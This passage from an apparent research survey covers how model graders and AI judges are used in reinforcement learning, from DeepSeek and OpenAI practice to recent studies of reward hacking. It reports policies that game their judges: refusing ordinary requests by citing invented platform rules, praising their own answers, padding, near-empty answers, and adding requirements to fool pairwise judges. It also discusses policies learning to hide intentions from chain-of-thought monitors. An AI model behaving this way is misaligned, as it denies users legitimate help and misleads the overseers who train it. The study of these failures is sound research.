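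For preferences, the evidence is much weaker. Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark for judges, has one part that consists of human votes between chatbot answers and another in which one of the two answers is correct. Whitehouse and colleagues collected these results:

| Judge | Agrees with human votes | Picks the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.1% | 57.6% |
| Ordinary reward model (27B, DeepSeek) | 68.3% | 66.7% |
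| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained as a judge | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| The same model after J1 training | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0% | 76.5% |

The judges' accuracy at identifying correct answers varies by 19 points, with the strongest reasoner well ahead. Their agreement with human votes differs by no more than 2.4 points, and an ordinary reward model is narrowly the best. J1 training raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on correct answers by 7.2 points but its agreement with people by only 0.4, even though over three-quarters of the training pairs came from ordinary chat. The 8-billion-parameter model's gains were closer together, at 4.5 and 3.9 points.

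One reason may be that there is little left to predict. The agreement rates that Casper and colleagues collected ranged from only 63 to 77%, and better reasoning cannot predict a choice that another person would have made differently. A judge that matches 68% of votes may therefore already be close to the best possible result, though the comparison is only suggestive because those rates came from different raters and different answers.

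Training on checkable problems should therefore help a judge with the parts of an open question that have a factual answer. It may learn to verify that 10 mg per kilogram comes to 200 mg for a 20 kg child, and perhaps to recall whether naproxen and ibuprofen are related. But it can learn which explanation is clearer, or how to weigh clarity against brevity, only from the preference labels. To show that training on checkable problems helps with more than the factual parts, researchers would have to train a judge on those problems alone and then test it on open-ended work against some measure other than preference, such as whether parents who read the answers give the right dose.

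## Where developers use model graders in training

A developer can train one chatbot with several kinds of reward, using different graders for tasks such as solving equations, repairing software and answering worried parents. DeepSeek's technical reports describe which graders it used for which tasks, and its choices changed with almost every model.

### DeepSeek-R1: programs first, reward models last

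*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, from a base model with GRPO on mathematics, programming and logic, and used programs to compute the whole reward. Half of the reward depended on correctness, which a program checked by comparing the policy's final answer with the known one or by running its code on prepared tests. The other half depended on whether the policy put its reasoning between the required markers. During training, the policy's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

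DeepSeek gives two reasons for not using neural reward models on these tasks. It had observed that policies exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the pipeline. The first reason is the overoptimisation criticism of RLHF, which DeepSeek treated as a practical limit on what it could build.

Using a checker probably also let DeepSeek loosen the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves from a reference model. DeepSeek set the penalty's weight at 0.001, a fortieth of the value in DeepSeekMath. It also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could drift a long way over the 10,400 steps of training. Drift matters less with a checker than with a reward model, because unusual reasoning doesn't change whether the final answer matches the known one.

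R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing. DeepSeek therefore trained the second model, R1, in alternating stages of imitation and reinforcement learning. In the first reinforcement learning stage, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. This reward slightly lowered programming performance when DeepSeek tried it on a smaller model, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable text. Developers can therefore also build a preference into a reward that a program computes.

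Reward models entered in the second reinforcement learning stage, where DeepSeek writes the reward as

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

Programs supplied the first term for reasoning prompts, and reward models supplied most of the second for general ones, so the two terms seem to apply to different prompts. GRPO compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so a reward model's score never has to outweigh a program's score. Both kinds of reward still change the same parameters, and training on one kind of prompt can damage what the policy learned from the other.

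DeepSeek says it used reward models to capture human preferences, but another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, produced the preference labels for helpfulness. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers four times, with the order chosen at random, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs whose average scores differed by more than 1. It also balanced the lengths of the winning and losing answers so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. DeepSeek trained a second reward model to recognise unsafe answers, using responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

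Only the last 400 of this stage's 1,700 steps included general prompts and reward models. DeepSeek had found that training for more steps on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. Its graph from training with the helpfulness model shows the reward rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls. Gao and colleagues had measured this pattern with a simulated rater, and here it appears in a developer's own work. But this is one graph with little detail about the run, and it does not show how quickly the problem appears in general.

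Stopping after 400 steps seems to have worked. Between the start and end of the stage, R1's score on AIME 2024 rose from 78.1% to 79.8% and its Codeforces rating from 1,746 to 2,029. Its results on two tests of general conversation rose far more, from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6% to 92.3% on Arena-Hard. The conversational gains are harder to interpret, because a version of GPT-4 judged both tests and DeepSeek had collected its preference labels with Arena-Hard's prompt format. In effect, DeepSeek had trained R1 to score well with a similar judge. DeepSeek concluded that scaling up reinforcement learning remained an open challenge for tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing.

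### DeepSeek-V3.2: a rubric for every general prompt

Eleven months later, DeepSeek was using a judge that writes its verdicts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had already described using that model's votes on answers to open-ended questions as feedback for its own training. On RewardBench, a benchmark for judges, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 87.0% with a single verdict and 89.6% with a majority vote of six. Voting raised its accuracy on reasoning from 84.3% to 89.2% but left its score on ordinary chat at 96.9%, where there was little room to improve.

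DeepSeek trained the model in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) with rule-based rewards on reasoning problems and on agent tasks, in which the model uses tools such as a search engine or a code editor. These rewards depended on the outcome, and DeepSeek added a penalty for length and a reward for consistent language. On general tasks, a generative reward model scored answers using a separate rubric for each prompt. DeepSeek does not say whether this judge was a version of DeepSeek-GRM, who or what wrote the rubrics, or how the judge combined the criteria.

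DeepSeek trained on all these tasks in a single stage, because a model trained on one skill after another tends to forget the earlier ones. The stage lasted thousands of steps, whereas DeepSeek had used reward models for 400 steps of R1's training. A judge with rubrics may stay reliable through more training than R1's reward models did, but DeepSeek changed too much else between the two models for the comparison to show this.

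One of those changes affects how much weight a judge's small preferences carry. For R1, DeepSeek divided each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For V3.2 it dropped the division, and the advantage became

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)$$

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives a judge's favourite among four answers scored 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.82 the same advantage as the only correct answer in a group of four checked by a program. Without the division, the favourite gets 0.015 and the correct answer gets 0.75. If both kinds of reward run from 0 to 1, which DeepSeek does not specify, the program's verdict now moves the policy fifty times as hard as the judge's slight preference. This protects the policy from trivial differences between scores, but not from a judge that is badly wrong and gives a flawed answer 0.9 and a sound one 0.3.

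### Models inside the checked tasks

Even when a program computed V3.2's reward, language models had often helped prepare the tasks. The largest set of agent tasks was 50,275 search problems. One model explored obscure topics with search tools and wrote questions with answers. Several other models then tried to answer the questions, and another model with search access checked all the answers. DeepSeek kept a question only if the checking model found the original answer correct and every other answer wrong.

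The filter selects difficult questions, but it can also select questions with wrong answer keys, because every competent attempt will disagree with a wrong key. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and that all attempts fail on a tenth of the 950 questions with correct keys. Comparing keys with attempts would then keep 95 good questions and up to 50 bad ones. If the checking model caught nine in ten of the wrong keys, only 5 bad questions would remain. The accuracy of the "rule-based" reward can therefore depend heavily on a language model's judgement before training starts. DeepSeek does not report how often its checking model made mistakes.

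DeepSeek also trained the search agent on ordinary requests for help where searching was useful. These had no answer key, so the judge scored the agent's responses with rubrics covering several aspects of quality. The agent therefore learned from both kinds of reward, which DeepSeek says served factual reliability and practical helpfulness.

For 4,417 other tasks, a model wrote the checker too. In a published example, a user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the hotel on the second day costs at least 800 yuan, that day's two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, and further limits apply to restaurant ratings and ticket prices. Finding such a plan takes a long search, but a short program can check one. The model wrote each task with a solution and a checker. If the checker rejected the solution, the model revised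 one or the other until the solution passed.

This procedure catches many errors, but a model can also make the two agree by weakening the check. DeepSeek then discarded any task that V3.2 failed in all 100 attempts, which removes impossible tasks but leaves those that are too easy to pass. The 24,667 software-repair tasks had a firmer basis because they came from real problems on GitHub and programmers' fixes for them. DeepSeek accepted a task only if the programmers' fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none of the others. Such tests can still miss faults, but they have been run against a fix that a person wrote.

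### DeepSeek-V4: the policy judges itself

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the most radical change, which is to use the policy itself as the generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. This replaces the reward models of RLHF, which DeepSeek says need many human annotations. DeepSeek prepares training data guided by rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves the same network's ability to write answers and to judge them. Programs and test cases still score tasks that are easy to verify.

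DeepSeek claims that this makes scoring "highly robust", because the judge can use all of the policy's reasoning ability. It also claims that a small but varied set of human annotations is enough. Its description of the method gives no figures for either claim. The first is plausible, given how much written reasoning helped the judges that Chen, Li and colleagues trained. A judge that is also the policy improves whenever the policy does, so the policy cannot simply become too capable for the judge to assess, as it might with a fixed judge.

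But the judge also has the same gaps in knowledge as the policy. If the model has not learned that a child who reacted to naproxen may react to ibuprofen, it will recommend 10 ml and, as a judge, will not penalize that answer. A rubric that lists the warning would correct this, but its author would have to know about the risk. Because both roles use the same parameters, training could also make the judge more lenient as it makes the answers more appealing. The human annotations presumably prevent this, but DeepSeek does not say how many it used, what they recorded or how it rewarded the judge for matching them.

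V4 also has a different final stage. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models, each with prompts and rewards for its own field. It then combined them without any grader. The final model writes its own answers, and training brings its probability for each possible next token closer to those of the specialists. The quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_i)$$

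where $\pi$ is the final model, $\pi_i$ a specialist and $w_i$ that specialist's weight. This is the same divergence as in the KL penalty, but here it draws the model towards its teachers instead of holding it near its starting point. If the model gives a word a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, that word adds $0.5 \times \log(0.5/0.05) = 1.15$ to the divergence. If both give it 50%, it adds nothing.

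DeepSeek made the change because mixing different rewards in one stage often harms performance. The change may also limit the kind of damage seen with R1, because a programming specialist that never trains against the judge for general tasks cannot lose its skill by optimizing for that judge's scores. But it does not prevent errors within a field. If the specialist for general questions has learned to pad its answers because the judge gives longer ones higher scores, the final model will learn to pad them too.

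### OpenAI: a judge that reads the policy

OpenAI has published much less about its rewards. It has not disclosed how it weights its reward signals or which tasks each grader scores. In the system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI states that it uses reinforcement learning to train such models to reason. It adds that they can reason about its safety policies when responding to potentially unsafe prompts, an ability it attributes to a method called deliberative alignment.

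In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe groups this method with Constitutional AI. In both, a capable model uses written safety rules to produce training data or evaluate the policy's answers. This makes it easier to update the policy's training when the rules change. If a company decides that its chatbot should no longer suggest doses for children, it can edit the judge's written rules, whereas with RLHF it would have to collect new comparisons or correct the old ones. Wolfe adds that the approach works only in areas where the judge is known to perform well.

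A safety policy is less specific than a reference answer or a rubric written for one prompt, so the judge has to decide which rules apply to the request and what they require. But the policy makes the source of the preferences unusually clear, because the company wrote down what it wanted instead of inferring it from raters' choices.

OpenAI also restricts what its graders may read, aiming to keep them from scoring the chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before it answers. OpenAI monitors this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If reinforcement learning rewarded a policy for acceptable-looking reasoning, the policy could learn to hide an intention to misbehave from the monitors while still acting on it.

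The rule against grading chains of thought has proved hard to keep. OpenAI discovered that graders had scored chains of thought in some of the training of its recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a reviewer for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, defines these graders as language models that read transcripts and produce scores that inform the reward. The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. OpenAI found the particular incidents less worrying after studying them, but it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make chains of thought less useful for monitoring.

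DeepSeek made a different choice for R1. Its helpfulness model scored only the final part of a response, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but its safety model also scored the reasoning, to find harmful content there. This is useful because anyone who runs R1 can read its reasoning, including any dangerous instructions in it. But a policy penalised for unsafe reasoning may learn to leave out the evidence, which is the risk OpenAI wants to avoid.

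### What developers call it

The Allen Institute's open models show how the name RLVR has spread. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes RLVR as a technique for domains where developers can construct prompts with verifiable answers. The institute trained its models on preferences, then applied RLVR to mathematics problems. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the last rounds used GSM8K and then MATH, a harder set of problems. As in *Tulu 3*, the institute used a reward model trained on preferences only to initialize the value model. The 1- and 32-billion-parameter versions used GRPO, which has no value model, so they did not need a reward model.

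By the end of the year, the institute was using the name RLVR more broadly. *Olmo 3* (2025) applied RLVR directly to a base model in separate runs for mathematics, code, precise instruction-following and general chat, and in one run that mixed them. The institute removed overlaps with the model's earlier training text, then released the data so that others could compare training algorithms. Removing the overlaps addresses the suspicion that memorised answers explain some of the gains reported for Qwen models. But a program can seldom decide whether a reply in general chat is good, so "verifiable" cannot mean the same there as in *Tulu 3* unless developers choose only chat prompts with checkable answers.

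The reports divide the work between programs and models as follows:

| Source | A program checks | A model scores | What guides the model grader | Name for the model-scored part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, for R1-Zero | Mathematics, code, logic | Nothing | | |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, for R1 | Mathematics, code, logic | Helpfulness and safety | Another model's preferences; safety labels | Preference-based rewards |
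| *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, RLVR stage | Problems with verifiable answers | Nothing | | |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Reasoning and most agent tasks | General tasks and some search tasks | A rubric for each prompt | Human alignment |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Tasks that are easy to verify | Tasks that are hard to verify | Rubrics and a few human annotations | Generative reward model, in contrast to RLHF |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | Undisclosed | Undisclosed in detail | Written safety policies, according to Wolfe | Deliberative alignment |

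DeepSeek's terms are not consistent either. It used "human alignment" for training in which a model applied rubrics. It contrasts V4's method with RLHF, and V4 no longer has a reward model that outputs a single number, but human annotations still help to train the judge and so affect the reward. R1's helpfulness model, by contrast, had the form of an RLHF reward model, but its labels came from another model.

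Researchers outside these companies use "verifiable" most loosely. Zhao and colleagues call their collapsed run RLVR, although a language model decided whether each answer matched the reference. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) applies the name to moral reasoning, with answers graded against rubrics that people wrote. The rubrics cover matters such as ethical considerations and the interests of those affected. Because GPT-5 was too expensive to use as the judge throughout training, the researchers built a judge from a model with 1.7 billion parameters to estimate how GPT-5 would apply the rubrics, and used its estimates as the "verifiable" reward. The smaller judge agreed with GPT-5 on 87.1% of one set of questions but only 69.2% of another, which concerns moral theory.

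Wolfe defines RLVR more strictly, reserving the term for rewards from deterministic rules. He treats rubrics as an attempt to extend RLVR to tasks that such rules cannot score. By his definition, most of the systems in the table use RLVR for only some prompts. The name of a training method is therefore a poor guide to whether the criticisms of RLHF apply to it. To judge that, a reader needs to know what computed the reward for each kind of task and where that grader's standard came from.

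## When the policy learns to exploit the judge

Researchers had mostly tested trained judges such as J1 and RM-R1 on fixed collections of answers from models that had never trained against those judges. Judging a policy in training is harder, because each update makes the policy produce more of whatever the judge overrates, and the judge soon has to score answers unlike any it was trained on. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested judges this way in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, training each policy for up to 1,200 steps.

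Liu, Yu and colleagues took their design from Gao and colleagues' work on reward models. In place of human raters, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored answers from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 training examples. The team trained smaller judges to predict these scores, trained policies against the judges with GRPO, and then had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. Because gpt-oss-120b gave no rewards while the policies trained, it could serve as the reference judge.

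The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some wrote only a score, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and then to match its scores, using a squared-error reward. The policies started from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B.

A policy's reward was the judge's expected score. If the judge gave a 60% probability to 8 and 40% to 9, the answer earned 8.4. Using the expected score separates answers that would otherwise get the same whole number, and GRPO then magnifies even small differences.

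### High agreement did not protect the judges

Every policy trained against a judge that did not reason ended up hacking it. The training judge's scores rose, in most runs to the maximum of 9, while the reference judge's scores rose for a time and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall, and neither did a KL penalty. These results resemble what Gao and colleagues found with reward models.

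Rubrics did not stop the policies from learning to exploit the judge either. Gpt-oss-120b wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14B judge used these rubrics both in its own training and when it scored the policy. Before the judge was trained, the rubrics raised its agreement with the reference judge from 41.7 to 60.9, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. After training, they raised it only from 87.8 to 89.7.

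The agreement figures for all the trained judges are a poor guide to how the policies turned out:

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Policies trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Hacked the judge |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Hacked the judge |
| 4B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 85.1 | Hacked the judge |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Hacked the judge |
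| 8B, reasoning for about 43 tokens | 79.9 | Hacked the judge |
| 8B, reasoning for about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Mixed, with some stronger policies |
| 4B, full reasoning | 85.9 | Pleased the reference judge |
| 8B, full reasoning, about 980 tokens | 89.3 | Pleased the reference judge |

The judge with the highest agreement failed, while training against a 4B judge whose agreement was nearly four points lower produced policies that the reference judge rated highly. Two 4B judges whose agreement differed by less than a point had opposite results. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement on ordinary answers, as most do, would have picked the one that failed.

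Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, came to a similar conclusion about a different problem. They trained a medical question-answering model with four graders that decide whether the evidence supports a claim. Whether the policy could learn from a grader depended on how the grader's outputs were distributed during training, not on its accuracy on held-out data. This makes sense because GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer in a group gets the same reward, even if those rewards are correct.

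### Refusals that won top marks

From the graphs alone, the judges with full reasoning seemed to solve the problem. As the policies' rewards rose, the reference judge's scores rose too, slowly at first and then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

Liu, Yu and colleagues then read the answers and found that the policy trained from Llama 3.1 8B was refusing ordinary requests, including one for a short essay about good habits. It cited an invented platform rule against the requested writing, and added text praising the refusal as if someone else had reviewed it. They found the same pattern throughout more than 100 answers. Both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b gave such answers high scores, even though they contained nothing useful to the user.

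The reference judge's instructions already included a rule and formatting safeguards against manipulative answers, because early trials had produced them. After finding the refusals, Liu, Yu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the second version of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On the creative-writing part, the refusing policy scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored lower on the hard prompts, at 39.1%. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did worse on the benchmark.

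A second experiment used a judge that compares pairs of answers, and rewarded each answer by its share of wins against the others in its group. The Llama policy trained this way scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3's 86.8%. It had learned to restate the request with extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements and mark down the other answer for missing them. Liu, Yu and colleagues ran only a small version of this experiment, because training with a pairwise judge takes about six times as long.

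The imitation stage may explain why the same exploits fooled both the reasoning judges and the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. A judge trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning probably shares its weaknesses. By contrast, gpt-oss-120b could detect the exploits that worked on judges trained without that stage. But the refusals also fooled GPT-4.1, which no judge in the study had been trained to imitate. Many language models may have trouble distinguishing an answer from comments about the answer when both appear in the same text.

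The result weakens the common safeguard of checking the training judge against a stronger model. Goel and colleagues used a stronger model to detect when their research planner had trained for too long, which worked because that model disagreed with the training judge. Here the reference judge had 30 times as many parameters as the 4B judge but still agreed with it about worthless answers. A person could see the problem by reading a few of the answers.

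That is also a reason not to exaggerate the danger of this exploit. A company would notice at once that its chatbot refused to write essays. It would also normally combine several rewards, and a refusal would score poorly on some of them. An exploit that left the answers readable but slightly worse would be harder to notice, and this experiment doesn't show how often such exploits occur.

### Using more than one judge

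If a policy learns one judge's errors, a second judge with different errors may correct them. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested this with the medical and scientific prompts and rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. They first trained the same 4-billion-parameter model against five judges separately, using identical rubrics. Scores on the English part of HealthBench rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. The difference between the best and worst judges was therefore about as large as the gain from training with the worst one.

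Training with these judges also led to long answers. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97% of the trained policy's answers reached a limit of about 4,000 characters, compared with 4% before training. When the evaluation cut answers off at that limit, the trained policy scored 0.208, worse than the untrained model's 0.266. With another judge, GPT-4o-mini, a direct penalty for length cut the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815 and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314.

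Averaging two judges' ratings did not help on its own. A policy trained on the average of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's and DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings scored 0.307, while one trained on DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings alone scored 0.338. Liu, Harrington and colleagues then added two steps and called the full method RaRE.

The first step gives more weight to a judge that is sure of its rating. The judge rates an answer from 1 to 5, and its weight is

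$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \text{Var}}$$

where Var is the variance of the ratings it considers possible. A judge that is certain of a 4 has a variance of 0 and a weight of 1. A judge that gives 1 and 5 equal probability has an average of 3, a variance of 4 and a weight of 0.2. A plain average of the two would be 3.5, while the weighted average is 3.83.

When the judges' scores for an answer differ by more than 1.2 points (a threshold set at 30% of the scale), the second step replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. This makes the answer's advantage zero, so the update neither reinforces nor discourages it.

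Dropping about 5% of the answers in this way raised the score for the Gemini and DeepSeek pair from 0.307 to 0.347. Confidence weights alone did not help a second pair, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, which scored 0.330. The full method reached 0.364, the best result on HealthBench. On GPQA-Diamond, the best ensemble scored 0.412, compared with 0.406 for the best single judge.

The HealthBench gain of 2.5 points is probably overstated, because GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges in the second pair, also graded the evaluation. The first pair gives a cleaner comparison because neither of its judges graded the test, and its gain over the best single judge was 0.8 points. The GPQA-Diamond result doesn't have this problem, but its 0.6-point difference amounts to less than one of the 99 test questions.

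More importantly, a second judge can help only if it disagrees with the first. The refusals fooled Qwen3 judges, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, which come from two companies. An ensemble of these judges would have confidently agreed on a high score, and neither of RaRE's steps would have taken effect. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of judges outside training to detect hacking that has already occurred, but such a panel would also miss an exploit that fools all its judges.

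### Adding a known bias to a clean judge

In ordinary training, nobody can say exactly when hacking begins, because nobody knows an answer's true quality and a real judge has many biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

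Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's quality, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Hacking means training raises average $B$ while average quality stays level or falls.

To observe the two parts separately, Wang and colleagues built a test environment called CHERRL, in which they add a bias of their own choosing. One judge scores the answer against its rubric. A second judge looks only for a chosen feature, and the answer earns a bonus of 0.5 if the feature is there:

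$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

with $b$ equal to 1 or 0. An answer that deserves 0.4 but has the feature gets 0.9 and beats a plain answer that deserves 0.8. The four features were certain words, a certain layout, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer within the answer itself. Each was tested on medical prompts from HealthBench and on a set of detailed instructions called VerInstruct, with Qwen3-4B as the policy.

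Hacking appeared in six of these eight settings, beginning between step 68 and step 478. The policy never exploited the bonus for blessings on VerInstruct or the bonus for layout on HealthBench, perhaps because it produced the rewarded feature too rarely in those settings for training to reinforce it.

Wang and colleagues explain the timing by how common the feature initially was in good answers. They measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 when the feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones. For example, if 30% of good answers and 45% of poor ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 and 0.45/0.55 = 0.82, and the ratio is 0.43/0.82 = 0.52.

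| Prompts | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |

On both sets of prompts, a higher ratio went with an earlier start. This fits how GRPO works. If good answers often contain the feature, the update reinforces it with the rest of the answer, so it spreads before the policy has gained anything from the bonus alone. If the feature occurs mainly in poor answers, their low scores slow its spread. Six runs are few, but the pattern suggests that biases toward features most closely associated with real quality cause problems soonest. Length is a likely example, since more complete answers are usually longer.

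Once hacking had begun, the feature usually spread fast, becoming at least 40% more frequent within 100 steps, but the layout spread more slowly. When asked directly to produce the layout, Qwen3-4B did so in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A policy may therefore exploit a bias slowly just because the required answer is hard to write.

The bonuses also made the trained models worse. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the clean judge alone. With the bonus for self-praise it scored 36.1, lower than before training. The bonuses for the other two biases it exploited there led to scores of 44.4 and 43.2, so hacking removed most of the gain from training but not all of it. On a strict test of instruction following, training with the self-praise bonus lowered the score from 31.7 to 23.7, while clean training raised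 it to 33.3.

This loss did not show up on Arena-Hard. The policy that learned to praise itself on VerInstruct scored 10.5 there, against 10.3 before training and 8.5 after clean training. Wang and colleagues suspect that its habits raised the score it got from the language model that judges the benchmark.

A bonus of 0.5 for a single feature is much cruder than the biases of most real judges, so CHERRL can't show how often hacking happens in practice. The "clean" judge is also a language model with its own biases, and is clean only in the sense that nobody added another. But developers know when hacking starts in CHERRL, so they can use it to test their alarms.

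### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

A real judge has many weaknesses, and a policy may never find some of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which weakness a policy would exploit first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, using seven judges that were meant to compare its answers with reference answers. Each weakness was a tendency to accept one of 14 kinds of near-empty answer, like those Zhao and colleagues had found judges accepting.

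A trick can spread only if the policy sometimes tries it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues measured both rates before training and multiplied them. With 256 answers per step, the expected number of rewarded tricks per step is

$$256 \times (\text{share of answers that use the trick}) \times (\text{share of those that the judge accepts})$$

They call this the trick's exposure. A trick that appears in 2% of the policy's answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. One that appears in only 0.5% of answers but that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2. The first trick is more dangerous, although an audit of the judge alone would rank the second higher.

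The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it began with the trick that had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the first trick in 6 of those runs, and the policy's habits alone in only 2. No trick with an exposure below 1.92 spread in these runs. Tricks with higher exposure also started earlier, roughly in proportion, as one would expect if a trick takes hold after it has earned a certain number of rewards.

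A comparison of two related judges again shows how little accuracy reveals about whether a judge can be exploited. On hard problems, the policy exploited the judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, and the one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of the three. The more accurate judge, which had been trained further as a grader, accepted one of the near-empty answers on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

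Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the policy could rarely solve. The way GRPO calculates advantages explains why. In a group of eight, a single accepted answer gets an advantage of 2.47 (with the sample standard deviation), while each of six accepted answers gets 0.54. The update therefore reinforces a trick that fools the judge much more strongly on a hard problem, where it may be the only accepted answer, than on an easy one, where honest solutions are accepted too. As a result, the judge's mistakes do the most damage on the problems from which a developer most wants the policy to learn.

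In each of four runs, a rule that rejected one of the tricks helped only briefly before the policy exploited another. In three of the four, the exposure figures recorded in advance had correctly predicted which trick the policy would exploit next.

These results depend heavily on how the policy was prepared. The original policy wrote near-empty answers only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues first trained it to write them by replacing about a quarter of its fine-tuning examples. Control runs without this step showed no exploitation in 300 steps. In later runs with only 3 to 3.8% of the examples replaced, exposure predicted the first trick in all six cases. Crude tricks may therefore not be a serious risk in a short run if the policy rarely uses them at the start. But the policies in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment needed 700 steps or more before their scores rose sharply,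 and a 300-step test would have missed that. An exposure audit also covers only the tricks that someone has thought to list, so it would probably miss one as unexpected as invented rules against writing essays.

### Asking the judge for evidence

Self-praise also appears when nobody has planted a reward for it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy trained with rubric rewards whose answers increasingly included claims to have met the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user wanted. The judge could still give such answers high scores. To measure how much the claims affected the scores, the researchers regraded the answers with stricter instructions, which required the judge to give no credit for a claim alone and to quote the text that satisfied each criterion about content.

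Requiring a quoted passage as evidence is sensible, because a claim such as "this answer explains the risk" contains no explanation to quote. The requirement works less well for criteria about the whole answer, such as a clear structure, because no single passage can show that they are met.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) proposes adding such rules during training. A language model searches groups of recent answers for serious flaws that appear only in the high-scoring ones. It turns each flaw into a negative criterion that a judge can check on a single answer. The model is instructed to return an empty list rather than penalise real quality. This precaution is reasonable, since negative criteria had made Li and colleagues' policy worse.

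Other developers screen answers before the judge scores them. In early experiments for *MEMENTO* (2026), which trains a model to manage long documents, the policy frequently hacked its judge. The developers then added a screen for hedging, ambiguity, excessive length and special tokens, using fixed rules and a separate call to a language model. An answer that fails the screen loses its whole reward. The developers also evaluate the policy with a much larger judge than the one used in training, so that exploiting the training judge does not inflate the reported accuracy. This helps with exploits specific to one judge, though the larger judge was from the same family.

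### Judges that can run programs

A judge that can count words can check an essay's length without relying on the policy's claim. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) introduces ReVeR, a judge that can write and run short Python programs. One model reads the instruction, without seeing any answers, and writes a rubric. A second scores each answer separately and decides for each criterion whether to read the text or run a program. Both models have 4 billion parameters and learned by imitating a larger DeepSeek model. Liu and Wang kept only the DeepSeek judgments that ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one. In that training data, the judge ran a program in 58.9% of cases.

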